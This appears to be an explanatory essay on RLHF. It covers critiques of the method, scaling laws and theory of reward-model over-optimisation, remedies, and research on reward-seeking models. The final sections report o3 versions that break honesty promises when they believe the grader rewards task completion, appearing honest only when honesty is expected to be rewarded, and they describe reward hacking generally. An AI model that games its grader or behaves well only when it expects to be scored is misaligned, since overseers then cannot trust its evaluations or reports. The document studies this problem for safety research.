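The researchers who brought the loop to language models wanted to make AI safer. OpenAI argued in 2019 that a learned reward can include requirements such as "don't lie", and that the work was a step towards methods such as debate, in which AI systems help people judge answers they couldn't assess alone. The InstructGPT paper, which Christiano co-wrote, adds that training a model on human judgements is part of several proposals for controlling systems more capable than people. It also argues that testing safety methods on real products shows researchers what works, and that their low cost gives companies little reason to avoid them.

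Critics reply that the method doesn't solve what has always been the central problem with reinforcement learning, choosing a reward that captures what people want. RLHF doesn't specify which judgements should supply that reward. In practice, it may come from a contractor who thinks about a response for a few seconds. RLHF also gives no guidance when an action has consequences too complicated for any rater to follow.

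*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of its contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed OpenAI's instructions in judging responses to its customers' prompts. The researchers didn't claim that these were the right people to decide. The loop can be used with different priorities, so the researchers also had to choose what labellers should value most. They told labellers to put helpfulness first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

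The objection is strongest for tasks that people can't judge. For tasks they can judge, such as summarization, the loop solves part of the problem, since nobody has written a formula for a good summary. The 2019 and 2020 projects also show that careful work with raters changes what a model learns, although the developers still choose what raters should value.

Some safety researchers blame RLHF for making chatbots good enough to sell, and so for helping to start the race between Google and Microsoft that followed ChatGPT. Christiano answered that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway. He guessed that without the ChatGPT release, highly capable AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. He thought the strongest argument against his work was that the more ambitious methods meant to build on RLHF didn't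 work well on models of GPT-3's size, so the research could have waited.

Later experience counts somewhat against Christiano's first answer. In 2023, many companies doubted they needed more than supervised training, but Lambert reports that companies that adopted RLHF early did better. This suggests that supervised training was a weaker substitute than Christiano thought, but it doesn't show how long the field would have taken to develop RLHF without him.

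## When more optimisation makes behaviour worse

Laboratories use far more computing for reinforcement learning than they used to, so it matters how far they can optimise a policy against a learned reward. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overestimates it, and training makes both kinds of response more likely. Over-optimisation begins when further training raises the score but makes behaviour worse by the standard the reward is meant to measure.

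### How selection collects errors

Suppose response quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution, so the errors average zero across all responses. If a developer draws 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that score averages 2.50, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. With 1,000 responses, the highest score averages 4.58, and half of it is still error.

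Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for errors of this kind. The share of a rise in score that reflects real quality is

(variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

With errors like these, quality still rises, but more slowly than the score. Behaviour gets worse only if the errors inflate the scores of bad responses. Suppose instead that the reward model scores 999 responses in 1,000 perfectly, but the remaining one exploits a fault in the model and scores 6 when its quality is −2.

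| Responses drawn | Chance that a faulty one wins | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.58 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.84 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.99 | −0.07 |

When the reward model picks from 1,000 responses, the user gets a slightly worse answer than one chosen at random. Yet the model ranks at least 99.8% of random pairs correctly, and a test of 1,000 such pairs would contain only about two faulty responses.

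### Measuring the decline with a gold model

Tracing the whole rise and fall takes more human judgements than researchers can afford to buy. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, and treated its score as the true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always picking the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the scores from both that model and the gold model.

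One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a 12-million-parameter reward model picked the best of 10 answers, it chose "A sponge". From 100 answers it chose a sentence about a tornado. The reward model's score for its choice rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000 answers it chose one about a pothole, which got a higher gold score than the sponge, 0.55, so the gold model is also imperfect at scoring riddles.

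Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores followed smooth curves. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, and let α and β be positive constants that depend on the reward model. The gold score relative to the start was

- *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-n sampling
- *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning

The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2β*d*, so the curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the whole gain is gone. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the peak is at *d* = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt to reach.

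The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula has been tested more rigorously. The researchers chose it from results with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and it also used more to over-optimise. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the small model's score, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

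Larger reward models led to higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed as the reward model grew, while β fell steadily. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to responses unlike those in the training data, so a lower β suggests that larger reward models stay accurate further from that data.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.686, and four passes over the same comparisons reduced it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

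Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both performed best at almost the same KL divergence.

The experiment measures only the gap between a reward model and its source of labels. If the raters are misled or prefer flattery, a policy at the top of the gold curve can still behave badly. The gold model and the small ones had the same architecture, so they may have made some of the same errors that a person would have caught.

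### What later studies confirmed and revised

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that, like DPO, train the policy directly on comparisons. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, followed the reinforcement-learning curve, which fitted it with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for response length changed the results but didn't eliminate over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

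The study of Gao's group left open how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the attainable gain grows in proportion to

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence. A policy that moves a long way on few comparisons therefore gains little from the extra distance. The square root of log *M* also grows very slowly. It rises by only 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000, which is 500 times as many.

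To test the formula, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the peak gold score that each reward model could achieve. For the smallest reward model, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M* itself. Log *M* explained 99.0%, barely less than its square root, although the square root fit better for the two larger reward models when the labels had no noise. A smooth curve that fits from 600 comparisons upwards also suggests that the threshold of 2,000 isn't general.

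When Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, about a third of them changed, but the gains still grew at roughly the same slow rate. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of existing samples that imitates the ideal KL-penalised policy. They didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning or use human labels.

Studies disagree on whether more capable policies over-optimise more. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites research on misspecified rewards in which more capable agents often got a higher reward but did worse at the real task. Gao's team saw no such pattern, but they compared only two policy sizes. The 2026 review also cites a result in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. Both were trained directly on comparisons, a method in which the policy is also the reward model, so the larger policy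 was also a larger reward model.

### What theory rules out

A reward model's average error on its training data is a poor predictor of its error on the responses a trained policy will write. In the example with the faulty response, the fault occurs in 0.1% of the training responses and causes an error of 8, so the average error is 0.001 × 8 = 0.008. If a policy always exploits the fault, such responses become 1,000 times as common, and the reward model's average error on the policy's responses is 8.

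Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measured regret, which is how far a policy trained on the learned reward falls short of the best possible policy. A low enough average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret, but how low it must be depends on the data distribution. They proved that for any fixed level of error, however small, some data distributions allow a reward model to meet it and still produce a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point.

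A KL penalty can limit the damage if very large errors are rare enough. An inequality that Aouad and colleagues use for quality also applies to the reward model's error *Z*. For any positive number *t*, a policy at KL divergence *K* from the reference policy has an average error of at most

(*K* + log E_ref[e^(*tZ*)]) / *t*

where E_ref is the average over the reference policy's responses. If the errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, this becomes *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2. The best choice of *t* gives a limit of σ√(2*K*), so a small KL divergence allows only a small average error.

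The limit disappears if the errors are heavy-tailed, which here means that the average of e^(*tZ*) is infinite for every positive *t*. Suppose the error exceeds any large number *z* with probability 1/*z*². Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion responses. A policy could write such a response once in every 10,000 and otherwise behave exactly as before. This would raise its average score by at least 100 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0017. With normal errors and σ = 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.06 points.

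The change would therefore barely affect the penalty, even though 9,999 responses in 10,000 are no better than before. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. When errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward and stay close to the reference policy, yet are no better than it. However, the errors looked light-tailed in the real reward models they measured.

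Light-tailed errors alone don't make optimisation safe. In the faulty-response example, no error exceeds 8, but quality still collapses because the errors fall on bad responses.

### How well the remedies work

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in their main experiments. Adding one raised the policy's score from the reward model at each level of KL divergence, but not its gold score. The penalty only made training settle at a point that a developer could also have reached by stopping early. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

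In the faulty-response example, the results depend heavily on the penalty strength. By the formula for the best policy in step four, a strength of 2 gives faulty responses 1.7% of the time and an average quality of 0.46. A strength of 1 gives 20% and 0.41, and a strength of 0.5 gives 96% and −1.83. No strength gives an average quality above about 0.58, whereas choosing the best of 100 responses gave 2.08. Best-of-n can make a response at most *n* times as likely, however high its score, but the penalised policy multiplies a response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Real faults are probably less extreme, since reinforcement learning reached a higher peak than best-of-n in the gold-model experiments.

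Early stopping requires no extra training, but the developer has to find the point where behaviour is best, and the reward model's score can't identify it because it keeps rising afterwards. People can instead compare versions of the policy saved at different points in training, as Bai's team had crowdworkers do. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the permitted KL divergence grow with log *M*, which adds about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in comparisons. Their rule is more useful for deciding how the limit should grow than for choosing its value, because reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n.

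**Fresh comparisons.** Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to predict the benefit of repeated rounds. If a policy covers the distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is

*k* × (*d*/*k*) × (α − β log(*d*/*k*)) = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*)

Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount, 0.69β*d*, so going from four rounds to eight helps as much as going from one to two but takes four times as much labelling. The formula assumes that α and β don't change between rounds, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

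*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF. In each of four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled new responses. The policies had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. After one round, policies that moved beyond a KL divergence of about 200 had negative gold scores, meaning they were worse than the starting model. After four rounds, policies at that distance kept positive scores if each round restarted from the original model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

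The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarting the policy from the original model each time, as Bai's team had done. Pooling gives the last reward model four times as much data, so these results don't isolate the effect of fresh responses. But reward models trained only on the latest round, with no more data than the first model had, also prevented the collapse.

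Policies that started from the previous round's policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, even with new reward models. Their responses had become too uniform, which left little room for improvement in later rounds. Averaging the weights of older and newer policies helped overall, but the worst runs still didn't recover. A better reward model is therefore most useful if the developer also goes back to a policy from before the over-optimisation.

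The results agree with the Atari experiments, in which lasting reward hacking appeared only when the reward model had stopped learning. But four rounds of accurate labels still left a gap between the learned reward and the gold score, a limit that the Atari experiments didn't show.

**Ensembles.** In the first example, where quality and error have equal variance, half of the gain is real. Averaging three reward models with independent errors raises that share to three quarters, but it doesn't reduce a fault that all three share. Taking the lowest of the three scores is more cautious, because only one model has to give a faulty output a low score.

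Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds. Averaging the scores of the smaller models did little better than using the newest model alone. With the 160-million-parameter models, both averaging and taking the lowest score worked better, and by the fourth round they did nearly as well as pooling all the data. Because these models had trained on different rounds, the results are weaker evidence about the usual ensemble, whose members train on resamples of the same comparisons. Running several models also takes more memory and computing throughout policy training.

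Larger reward models and fresh comparisons have the best measured effects because both raise the peak of the curve. KL penalties and early stopping mainly determine where on the curve the policy ends up. But most of the measurements come from small models rated by another model, so the size of each benefit may differ with human raters.

### Policies that aim at the grader

A policy can exploit a faulty reward without representing the reward, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. A capable language model can also reason about its grader, the process that scores its outputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

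Reward seeking differs from reward hacking, and *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each without the other. A program that spins in circles to score points in a boat game is hacking its reward without having any concept of reward. A coding model that could cheat on its tests, but refrains because a grader would probably catch it, is seeking reward without hacking it.

The coding model's behaviour is exactly what its developers want, so watching it won't reveal the reason. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about their graders:

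1. They wrote two sets of synthetic documents. In one, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the two preferences are reversed.
2. They trained one copy of a model on each set.
3. They gave both copies tasks in which the model had to choose between finishing the work and keeping an explicit promise to be honest.
4. They measured how much the copies differed.

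Stating the preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might not have believed it, or might have recognised a test and tried to please the evaluator. The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
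|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version was honest when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, so an ordinary honesty test could have made it look trustworthy. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, although the trend varied between tasks. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, behaviour changed much less over the run. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training to exploit rewards increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

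*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3, before and after training with verifiable rewards, and didn't find the effect. Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so this doesn't refute the original finding, but it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

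Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the hypothesis that more varied training is one such pressure, making reward-seeking more likely. In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

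Suppose a trick that works in one environment starts with a relative weight of 0.1, and the general strategy of working out what the grader wants starts with 0.001. Both earn the same reward, and training multiplies the weight of a successful strategy by up to e¹⁰. With a single environment, both weights grow by that factor, so the trick stays 100 times as common. With ten environments and the same total training, the trick's weight grows only by a factor of e, to 0.27, because it works in just one of them. The general strategy's weight still grows by e¹⁰, to about 22, which makes it roughly 80 times as common as the trick. This assumes that what the model learns about graders in one environment carries over fully to the others.

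### What carries over to rewards learned from comparisons

Højmark and colleagues count reward models as graders, and a policy trained on comparisons could also benefit from predicting what raters like. But the documents in the o3 experiment described a grader for verifiable rewards, and the Olmo project also tested training with verifiable rewards. Neither isolated the effect of training on a reward model fitted to comparisons.

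The effect may well be weaker in conversation. Højmark and colleagues point out that in ordinary chat a model could rely on rough rules about what satisfies users, yet reason explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training environments. A coding task may contain clues about the tests that will score the solution, whereas a rater's taste is harder to infer. On the other hand, training on many kinds of prompt with one reward model should favour a general strategy for getting high scores from that model.

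Fresh comparisons also work less well against reward-seeking than against over-optimisation. Raters can mark down an exploit they see, but a policy that correctly predicts their answers gives them nothing to mark down, and more accurate reward models don't change that. To detect reward-seeking, researchers need tests like the o3 experiment, which separate what the grader rewards from what the developers want.
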